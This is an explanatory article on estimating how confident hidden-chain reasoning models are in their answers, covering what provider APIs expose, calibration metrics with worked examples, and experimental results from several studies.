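# Estimating the confidence of reasoning models whose chains of thought are hidden

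## What can a user see of a reasoning model, and what must a confidence score do?

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through extra training, to write a long chain of thought before its final answer, whereas an ordinary chat model starts its reply at once. In the chain of thought, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail, and it then draws on all of this text in its reply. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over their whole vocabulary. According to OpenAI's developer guide as of 22 November 2026, the chain of thought can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

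The tokens in this chain of thought are called reasoning tokens, and customers of the large commercial services pay for them without seeing them. This began in September 2024, when OpenAI launched o1-preview and o1-mini. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that OpenAI billed the new tokens as output but left them out of the response. A chain that the provider generates but does not return is called a hidden chain. Some providers return a short summary of it instead, called a reasoning summary. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can make the chain available. OpenAI explains in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (June 2026) that its open-weight gpt-oss models give access to the raw chain and its hosted models do not.

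Anyone who relies on an answer usually wants to know how likely it is to be right. With an ordinary model, one source for such an estimate is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token it produced. If a model names a city with probability 0.9, the log-probability is about −0.105, and the 0.9 can be read as the model's confidence in that choice. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, as it stood in June 2026, a developer describes using log-probabilities as an indicator of confidence in answers based on retrieved documents. The developer's team had to drop them when it moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini, a reasoning model, and the developer asks whether anyone knows another method.

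### One request and its response

Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI reasoning models*, a July 2025 page for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, shows a complete exchange with o4-mini. The request includes a question about a 2020 research paper on why language models produce repetitive text. Its settings specify medium reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons, and a detailed summary of that reasoning.

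The response has three parts. The first is a reasoning item with a two-paragraph summary, which recounts what the paper argues. The second is the answer, an essay in five numbered sections. The third is a usage record, which lists 16 input tokens and 974 output tokens, 384 of them reasoning tokens. The customer pays for those 384 tokens but sees only the summary, which doesn't show whether the model hesitated or considered and rejected another reading of the paper. The response also doesn't include probabilities for the answer's tokens. A harder question or a longer answer would return the same three parts in different sizes.

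Microsoft warns that the service does not produce a reasoning summary for every request. In the thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply relaying internal information from OpenAI describes these omissions as known behaviour for o3, especially when the request includes tools.

Reasoning models generate hidden text for easy questions too. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Thinking* includes a sample request that asks a Gemini model to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0. The model answered x = −2 using 1,525 tokens in total, 886 of them for reasoning.

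### What the three large providers return

OpenAI does not expose the raw chain of thought, and Google returns only summaries of it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of 25 November 2026, states that no display setting returns the raw chain and that a different model writes the summary. Anyone estimating confidence from the summary is therefore reading wording that is not the reasoning model's own. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, as of January 2026, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full thinking, but customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models had to ask their account team.

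Log-probabilities are the least settled part of the interface. Microsoft's page of July 2025 lists them, along with temperature, among the parameters that reasoning models do not support. But in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, as of 1 May 2026, one user reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probabilities of the tokens they had produced. Asking for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. The two requests whose settings the thread gives had reasoning effort at "none", so the models were answering without a chain of thought. This exception probably does not help with the newest models, since OpenAI's guide of November 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as rejecting that setting.

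User reports also suggest that Google has been withdrawing log-probabilities. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, several users report that they stopped working on the Gemini 2.5 models around 24 October, apparently of 2025. By late April 2026, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, requests for them to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail with a message that the model does not support them. In August 2026, the forum member J_Kvt found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Google therefore seems to have switched the feature on and off more than once, and a method that depends on it could suddenly stop working. Anthropic's sample responses contain no log-probabilities.

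Their return would help less than it may appear. Write q for the question, r for a chain of thought and a for an answer. What the user wants to know about is how firmly the model as a whole favours a, and that is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

The log-probabilities of the visible answer measure only how likely that answer is given the one chain that the model wrote. If that chain settles on a wrong answer, the wrong answer can still have a probability close to 1.

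The user has also largely lost control of temperature, the setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution from which a model draws its tokens. Lowering it makes repeated runs more alike. Anthropic returns an error for any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors, and from the API version of 21 October 2026 it rejects every request that sets one, on any model. Google declared the parameter deprecated and in July 2026 told developers to remove it from requests to its then newest Flash and Flash-Lite models. As of September 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the service ignores custom values. OpenAI's handling is less clear. A poster in the thread of May 2026 observes that GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature, but suspects that the service may discard it.

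The table sets these facts side by side. Where a cell rests on another source than the provider's own guide, it names that source.

| | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 | Google, 6 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain | Not returned | Not returned | Not returned |
| Summary | On request, if the model supports it | On request; off by default on the newest models | On request |
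| Count of reasoning tokens | Separate figure | Within the total of output tokens | Separate figure |
| Reasoning effort | Up to seven levels, from "none" to "max" | Levels from "low" to "max"; token budgets on older models | Levels from "minimal" to "high"; token budgets on Gemini 2.5 |
| Temperature | Unsupported on o-series models (Microsoft, July 2025); accepted by GPT-5.1 and later, effect unclear (forum users, May 2026) | Error for any value but the default; error for every value from the October 2026 version | Ignored on Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google Cloud, September 2026) |
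| Log-probabilities | Unsupported on o-series models (Microsoft, July 2025); partly returned by GPT-5.1 to 5.4 (forum users, May 2026) | None in the sample responses | None from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash (J_Kvt, August 2026) |

When the reasoning is hidden, the token count is the information users can most often still see, though not through every interface. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user complained that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface didn't report reasoning tokens separately. The response listed 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175, so the missing 142 are presumably the hidden ones. Anthropic's users have to make a similar estimate by subtracting the length of the visible text from the billed output.

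The providers give brief reasons for hiding the chain. Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that a raw chain may contain harmful content or reveal information such as the developer's instructions. It also describes certain limits on reusing encrypted reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

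If a provider's terms prohibit extracting the hidden chain of thought, a confidence method cannot use it. Anthropic also notes that several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, may refuse a request that tries to get them to include their internal reasoning in the reply. A prompt about confidence is therefore safer if it asks the model for a number rather than an explanation of its reasoning.

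### The signals that remain

A black-box method, which uses only what the interface returns, can still use four signals. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model gives, in words or numbers, when the prompt asks for one. Its accuracy has to be tested by experiment. The agreement score is the share of repeated samples that give the same final answer, and the user pays in full for every sample. The count of reasoning tokens may indicate difficulty, because OpenAI and Google both describe models that reason for longer on more complex requests. An outside model's judgement is the probability that a second model assigns to the answer after reading the question and answer but not the chain.

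### What a confidence score has to do

A confidence score can be good in two ways. One is calibration, which means that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. The other is ranking, which only requires that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Experiments on confidence mostly report three metrics, which weigh calibration and ranking differently.

Take n answers. Answer i has confidence c_i between 0 and 1 and outcome y_i, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin b, which holds n_b answers, it compares the average confidence with the share of right answers, and it weights the gap by the size of the bin:

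$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better and 0 is perfect. The third metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. With n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones, it is the share of right-wrong pairs in the correct order, where a tie counts as half:

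$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would not change it.

Suppose that a model answers ten questions, gets five right, and attaches these confidences:

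| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Outcome | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, only one is in the wrong order, because answer 5, which is wrong, has a higher confidence than answer 6, which is right. The AUROC is therefore 24/25 = 0.96, which is excellent, but calibration is very poor. All ten confidences fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.945 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.445. The squared errors sum to 0.0066 for the five right answers and 4.2519 for the five wrong ones, and dividing the total by ten gives a Brier score of 0.426.

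A score that assigns 0.5 to every answer has an ECE of 0, because half of the answers are right. Its Brier score is 0.25, which is also better than the first score's. But it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. On the same data, the constant score is better by ECE, and the first score is much better by AUROC.

Which of them is right depends on the use. Someone with time to check four of the ten answers by hand would pick the four with the lowest confidence and find four errors. But someone deciding whether to act on answer 7 alone would be badly misled if they took its confidence of 0.93 literally.

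A score that ranks well can at least be corrected. The user can measure accuracy at each confidence level on past questions with known answers, then replace the raw score with that accuracy. Here the rule could be that 0.94 and above becomes 5/6, since five of the six answers at that level were right, and anything lower becomes 0.

| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as given | 0.445 | 0.426 | 0.96 |
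| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Confidence after the correction | 0 | 0.083 | 0.90 |

The last row overstates the method's performance because the correction is fitted and tested on the same ten answers. It would do worse on new questions, and a user without a stock of checked answers cannot make the correction at all. No such correction could make the constant score rank answers, because it gives them all the same value.

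AUROC is also unstable when a model is nearly always right. With 98 right answers out of 100, it depends entirely on where the two wrong answers rank in confidence. Within one bin of the ECE, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. ECE also changes with accuracy, even if the confidences stay the same. A model that reports 95% every time has an ECE of 0.45 on questions of which it gets half right, and an ECE of 0 on easier ones of which it gets 95% right. An improvement in ECE from an ordinary model to a reasoning model can therefore come from better answers alone.

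## Do reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models?

Reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately than other models on hard reasoning tasks, although part of the improvement in calibration comes from better answers. Results on factual questions are mixed. Most of the experiments used open models, whose chains of thought the researchers could read, cut short and rewrite, so the results apply only partly to models with hidden chains.

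### OpenAI's tests of o1 in 2024

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, in November 2024, two months after the launch of o1-preview and o1-mini. Each question has a single answer that is easy to check, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong.

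The researchers then tested confidence in two ways. The first test asked for a best guess and a percentage. Higher percentages did go with more right answers, and o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, just as GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini. But every model's accuracy was well below its stated confidence. The second test, which didn't ask for a percentage, put each question to the model 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. On this test o1-preview was the best calibrated of all the models, and its frequencies roughly matched its accuracy.

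We can learn little about reasoning itself from these results. Wei and colleagues relate the differences to model size, and they plot calibration without giving ECE values. They also kept the questions on which GPT-4 tended to fail, which makes every model look more overconfident than it would on an ordinary sample.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 1.0% of the questions and o1-preview 9.2%, while GPT-4o mini declined 0.9% and o1-mini 28.5%. OpenAI's first reasoning models declined more often than its ordinary ones, but later experiments on open models found that reasoning models declined less often.

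### Six reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

A better test compares models that differ in their reasoning and in as little else as possible. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models from four families of open 32-billion-parameter models, each with the ordinary model of its family. The test used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four datasets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which are hard multiple-choice tests.

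The factual questions serve as a control. A chain of thought does little to help a model recall a fact, so reasoning models and other models get about the same number right. If the reasoning model still has a lower ECE, higher accuracy cannot be the reason.

Every model received the same prompt, which asked it to reason its way to an answer, then assess its confidence in that answer by going over its thinking so far, and finally pick one of ten confidence classes. The classes run from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), and include "Less than even" (0.4 to 0.5) and "Very good chance" (0.7 to 0.8). The prompt required only the answer and the label at the end.

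Three of the six reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1) rarely carried out the second step. For these, Yoon and colleagues let the model finish its chain of thought, replaced the end-of-thinking marker with a sentence that begins an assessment of the thinking so far, and had the model continue from there.

They report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 model-dataset pairs. The table shows their results on the factual questions for four of the six reasoning models. Each cell gives the ordinary model's figure, then the reasoning model's. The table omits QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking because the preprint prints identical figures for both on all six datasets, to three decimal places. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

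| Ordinary → reasoning model | Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | TriviaQA | 0.718 → 0.738 | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.176 → 0.150 | 0.769 → 0.795 |
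| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | NonambigQA | 0.517 → 0.470 | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.303 → 0.247 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.137 → 0.120 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | NonambigQA | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct → EXAONE-Deep | TriviaQA | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.178 → 0.175 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
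| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct → EXAONE-Deep | NonambigQA | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.302 → 0.289 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

All four reasoning models beat their counterparts on every measure of confidence, even where they got fewer answers right. The clearest case is GLM-Z1. Its accuracy on NonambigQA was 7 points lower than GLM-4's, but its ECE was 0.037 lower and its AUROC 0.078 higher.

The size of the gain varies a good deal. R1-Distill-Qwen cut the ECE on TriviaQA to a third but raised the AUROC by only 0.013. That rise could be chance, because when Yoon and colleagues drew five fresh samples of questions, the AUROC varied between samples by about 0.02 (one standard deviation) for both models. The drop in ECE was well outside the variation between samples.

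The ordinary Qwen model chose the 85% or 95% confidence class for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its ratings over more classes, and above 60% its stated confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. But it rarely stated a confidence below 55%, which worsens its calibration on a harder set such as NonambigQA, where about half of its answers were wrong.

On the multiple-choice sets, the reasoning models mostly had better ECE and Brier scores too, but they also answered more accurately, so the comparison no longer controls for accuracy. Their confidence could still be very poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.245 against 0.431 for the ordinary model, but its AUROC was 0.537 against 0.522, and both AUROCs are close to guessing. Either model's confidence would have given a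 user almost no help in choosing which answers to check.

The three exceptions to the general result all concern AUROC on these multiple-choice sets. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on both mathematical parts, and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct beat EXAONE-Deep on the rest of SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the format, since a non-reasoning model tends to give 95% if the answer it worked out is among the options and 85% if it has to settle for the nearest one. They regard this as an unearned advantage, but it is still a useful signal for ranking multiple-choice questions.

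The count of 33 apparently leaves out ECE on the multiple-choice sets. R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than its ordinary counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094), so a strict count over all three metrics gives 32 of 36. Excluding the two models whose rows are identical, the count is 20 of 24.

### What in the chain improves the number

Yoon and colleagues examined where the improvement comes from. They cut each chain at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its tokens, made the model stop thinking at that point, and recorded its answer and confidence. They used the two sets of factual questions because accuracy on them changes little when the chain stops early.

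For example, when asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-Qwen had the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point in its chain of thought. But its confidence rose after the statement that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell after a mention of Pericles, and rose again once Pericles was ruled out.

Over many questions, the calibration of the reasoning models improved steadily as the chain of thought progressed, and in most cases the trend was statistically significant. The ordinary models mostly showed no significant trend, and where they did, their calibration got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier score was best with no chain of thought.

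To test which parts of the chain matter, the researchers then had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's chains with one component removed. They gave each edited chain back to R1-Distill-Qwen and asked again for its answer and confidence.

| Chain given to R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
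| Without phrases of doubt ("I think", "maybe") | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the chain of thought hurt calibration most. The edited chain contained only the argument for the final answer, and on TriviaQA the model's ECE was slightly worse than with no chain. This would be expected if the model bases its confidence on the chain's contents, because a chain without doubts gives no reason for lower confidence. The test covers a single model, and another model edited the chains, but the effect was large on both datasets.

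Removing only the phrases of doubt made the model more overconfident, and almost all the confidence levels it stated were 95% or 65%. But the answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong, so AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.837.

Ordinary models improved too when Yoon and colleagues added three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's slow thinking to the prompt. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The baseline here asked for confidence in a second turn, which worked worse for GLM-4 than asking for everything in one turn. Against the single-turn baseline, its ECE still fell from 0.084 to 0.029. Across the three ordinary models and two datasets, the only figure that got worse against the single-turn baseline was the Qwen model's AUROC on NonambigQA, which fell from 0.720 to 0.696. Calibration therefore seems to depend less on the extra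 training that makes a reasoning model than on the kind of text the model writes before it answers.

### The effect of later training

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models at successive stages of training and found that training does affect how accurately they state their confidence. The first stage was the ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, then produced R1-Distill-Qwen. It used 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 contained long chains of thought. Another stage added reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that pass an automatic check. The 14B model from this stage, DeepCoder, was trained on code, and the 32B model, Skywork, on mathematics. The paper also compared a larger pair, DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1, through an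 API.

The prompt was a variant of SimpleQA's, with a chain of thought added. The test sets covered competition mathematics (AIME), science (GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA), logic puzzles (the reasoning part of LiveBench) and facts (SimpleQA and FreshQA). The table gives ECE for the larger models.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (fine-tuned on chains) | Skywork-32B (plus reinforcement learning) | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
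|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 | 0.570 | 0.136 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 | 0.354 | 0.082 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 | 0.427 | 0.160 |
| LiveBench, reasoning | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.389 | 0.081 |
| SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 | 0.515 | 0.324 |
| FreshQA | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.299 |

On the four reasoning sets, these results agree with Yoon and colleagues, and each stage of training brought a further gain. However, much of the largest drop in ECE came from better answers. On AIME, Qwen2.5-32B got 9.67% right with an ECE of 0.752. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was the sum of its accuracy and ECE, about 0.85. R1-Distill-Qwen got 65.7% right with an ECE of 0.240, and the same sum gives about 0.90. Stated confidence therefore hardly changed, while accuracy rose. Skywork's accuracy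 was 51.3%, lower than R1-Distill-Qwen's, but its ECE still fell, so its average confidence must have dropped to about 0.70.

AUROC also improved, though it does not automatically rise with accuracy. On AIME, it rose from 0.695 for the ordinary model to 0.813 after fine-tuning and 0.928 after reinforcement learning.

Relative to chance, the fine-tuned model's errors on AIME were easier to find than before fine-tuning, although Zeng and colleagues worry that fine-tuning makes errors harder to spot. They base this concern on the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong answers, which often fell after fine-tuning. On AIME it fell from 0.959 to 0.753. But random confidence scores would get an area equal to the share of wrong answers, and that share fell further, from about 0.90 to 0.34.

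The two papers' results differ on factual questions. On SimpleQA and FreshQA, the fine-tuned models had a higher ECE than the ordinary ones at both sizes. Reinforcement learning reversed most of this increase at 32B but little of it at 14B. Only DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its counterpart. Yet R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was among the models that did so well on TriviaQA in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. SimpleQA is far harder than TriviaQA for these models. The three 32B models got only 5% to 8% of it right, so the low end of the confidence scale matters most for calibration, and R1-Distill-Qwen seldom used that end. Zeng and colleagues also computed calibration only on the questions a model attempted, and the ordinary models declined many more. Across the two sets of facts, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 76 and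 Skywork 63. The ordinary model's ECE therefore covers fewer, perhaps easier, questions. Users would still notice that the fine-tuned model answers with high confidence where the ordinary one says it does not know.

How a model is asked for its confidence probably matters too. Yoon and colleagues repeated their test with a prompt that asked for a plain probability, such as 0.95, instead of one of ten labelled classes. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.184 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.380 on NonambigQA. The last value is no better than the ordinary Qwen model's 0.374 under the same prompt, and GLM-Z1 did clearly worse than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217). But with a plain number, the reasoning models ranked their answers better, as measured by AUROC, than their ordinary counterparts in all four families on both datasets. They also ranked them better than they had with labelled classes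 in the three families in the first table.

Users who want a probability they can take at face value should therefore have the model choose from labelled confidence classes, while those who only want to sort answers by confidence can ask for a number. The experiments support this advice for open 32B models on factual questions.

### Confidence before and after thinking

A model can report a number before it starts its chain or after it has finished, and the two numbers estimate different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write x for the question, z for the chain, ŷ for the answer and c for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right:

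$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

A reasoning model's confidence can mean the chance that it will solve the question at all, or the chance that the specific answer it reached through a specific chain of thought is right.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six of eight attempts. The best confidence to state before thinking is 0.75 for all eight. After thinking, it is close to 1 for the six correct attempts and close to 0 for the other two, if the model can tell them apart.

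CALIBER, a training method from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, asks for both numbers and rewards each against its own target. The number before thinking earns more the closer it is to the share of right answers over all attempts at the question, and the number after thinking is scored against the outcome of that one attempt. A third reward goes to right answers. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7B and a 30B model in this way and compared them with versions that used other rewards. These are the results on a set of mathematical problems with numerical answers:

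| Training | 7B: ECE | AUROC | 30B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Confidence before thinking only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Confidence after answering only | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

For CALIBER, the table scores the confidence stated after thinking. The 30B model that reported its confidence only before thinking had a low ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC of 0.508 is no better than guessing. It got 82.8% of the problems right and apparently gave nearly the same confidence each time, so its confidence, like the constant score of 0.5 in the earlier example, didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence stated after thinking separated them far better. All these figures are somewhat too favorable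 because the researchers chose each model's best checkpoint on the same problems they used to report results.

CALIBER's calibration advantage largely held on other subjects. Its 30B model had an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA and 0.111 on TriviaQA, lower than any rival's. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was about 5%, its ECE was 0.399, and one rival's was slightly lower.

On these other subjects, thinking itself changed the 7B model's stated confidence only a little, raising it by 4.97 points on average when its answer was right and lowering it by 3.61 points when it was wrong.

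The second row of the table is some evidence against the view that reinforcement learning improves calibration. When Finlay and colleagues rewarded only right answers, AUROC fell below that of the starting model at both sizes. On SimpleQA, the 30B model got 5.1% right with an ECE of 0.942, so it must have stated close to 99% confidence on nearly every question. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* also reports that rewarding correctness produces extremely overconfident models and that supervised fine-tuning leaves models better calibrated. However, it measures the probabilities of the tokens that carry a decision, not stated confidence.

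Zeng and colleagues found that AUROC rose on AIME after the same general kind of training. Their models differ from Cohere's in size, data and starting point, and the experiments don't show which of these differences matters. Since providers rarely publish training details, users can't tell from the label "reasoning model" whether that training improved or worsened the stated confidence.

### How much of this holds for a hidden chain

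A hosted model writes its visible reply after its hidden chain of thought, so any confidence number in that reply is given after thinking, which is the better of the two kinds. The three-step prompt and the ten labels also work through any interface, because the user only needs to get back the answer and the label. Podolak and Verma (2025) also argue in *Read Your Own Mind* that reasoning helps bring out a model's confidence signals.

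Users cannot reopen a hidden chain to insert the assessment sentence. In tests without it, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.063 on TriviaQA and 0.187 on NonambigQA, still far below the ordinary Qwen model's 0.129 and 0.297. But it lost its gain in ranking, with AUROCs of 0.763 and 0.718, marginally below the ordinary model's 0.769 and 0.720.

Random sampling had a similar effect. Yoon and colleagues ran their main tests with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Users of hosted reasoning models often cannot choose that setting, because Anthropic and Google now fix the temperature on their newest models. At a temperature of 0.6, R1-Distill-Qwen still had a better ECE (0.070 on TriviaQA) and Brier score than the ordinary model, but its AUROC of 0.767 was again about the same.

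For this model at least, a user could count on less overconfidence on questions of fact under realistic conditions, but not on better ranking. Larger models may do better. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage in Brier score on NonambigQA grew with model size. DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest reasoning model that Zeng and colleagues tested, was the only one to beat its counterpart on both sets of factual questions, though its ECE on SimpleQA was still 0.324.

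None of these experiments covers the hosted models of 2026. The only models with hidden chains in these experiments are o1-preview and o1-mini, and Wei and colleagues found clear overconfidence in both. Users of a current model have to measure its calibration on relevant questions with known answers, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

Measuring calibration takes a fair number of questions. If 80 of 100 answers labelled "Highly likely" are right, the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, so the true figure probably lies between 72% and 88%. With only 25 answers and the same accuracy, the range is about 64% to 96%, too wide to tell good calibration from substantial overconfidence.

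## Does more thinking keep improving calibration?

More thinking improves calibration when it also improves accuracy. Once accuracy has levelled off, extra thinking tends to raise only the stated confidence, which worsens calibration. Most of the direct evidence comes from two hosted models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Tests on newer models have had mixed results.

A user can have a model use more tokens on a question by choosing a higher effort setting, and the model then decides how to use them. Someone who runs an open model can force the chain to continue after the model tries to end it. Anyone can send the first attempt back in a new request and ask for a review. Results for one method may not hold for the others, because a higher setting produces a new chain, forced continuation extends an existing one, and a review starts with new instructions.

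Evidence is mixed on whether forcing a model to continue reasoning improves its calibration. Yoon and colleagues saw no gain, while Podolak and Verma report gains from forcing a model to reason at length. Users of models with hidden chains can't force a continuation.

### How the same rise in confidence can help or hurt

If a model is overconfident in every bin, all the gaps in the ECE have the same sign, and the formula reduces to a difference between two averages:

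$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(b) - \mathrm{acc}(b)\bigr) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

For such a model, the ECE falls when accuracy rises more than mean confidence does, and it increases when accuracy rises less. Suppose a higher effort setting raises a model's mean confidence from 0.85 to 0.92 on two sets of questions. One set has science problems that the model can work out with more time, and the other asks for obscure facts that it mostly doesn't know.

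| Questions | Effort | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science problems | Low | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Science problems | High | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Obscure facts | Low | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Obscure facts | High | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The model's confidence changed in exactly the same way on both sets. A researcher who tested only the science problems would conclude that effort improves calibration, and one who tested only the facts would conclude that effort worsens it.

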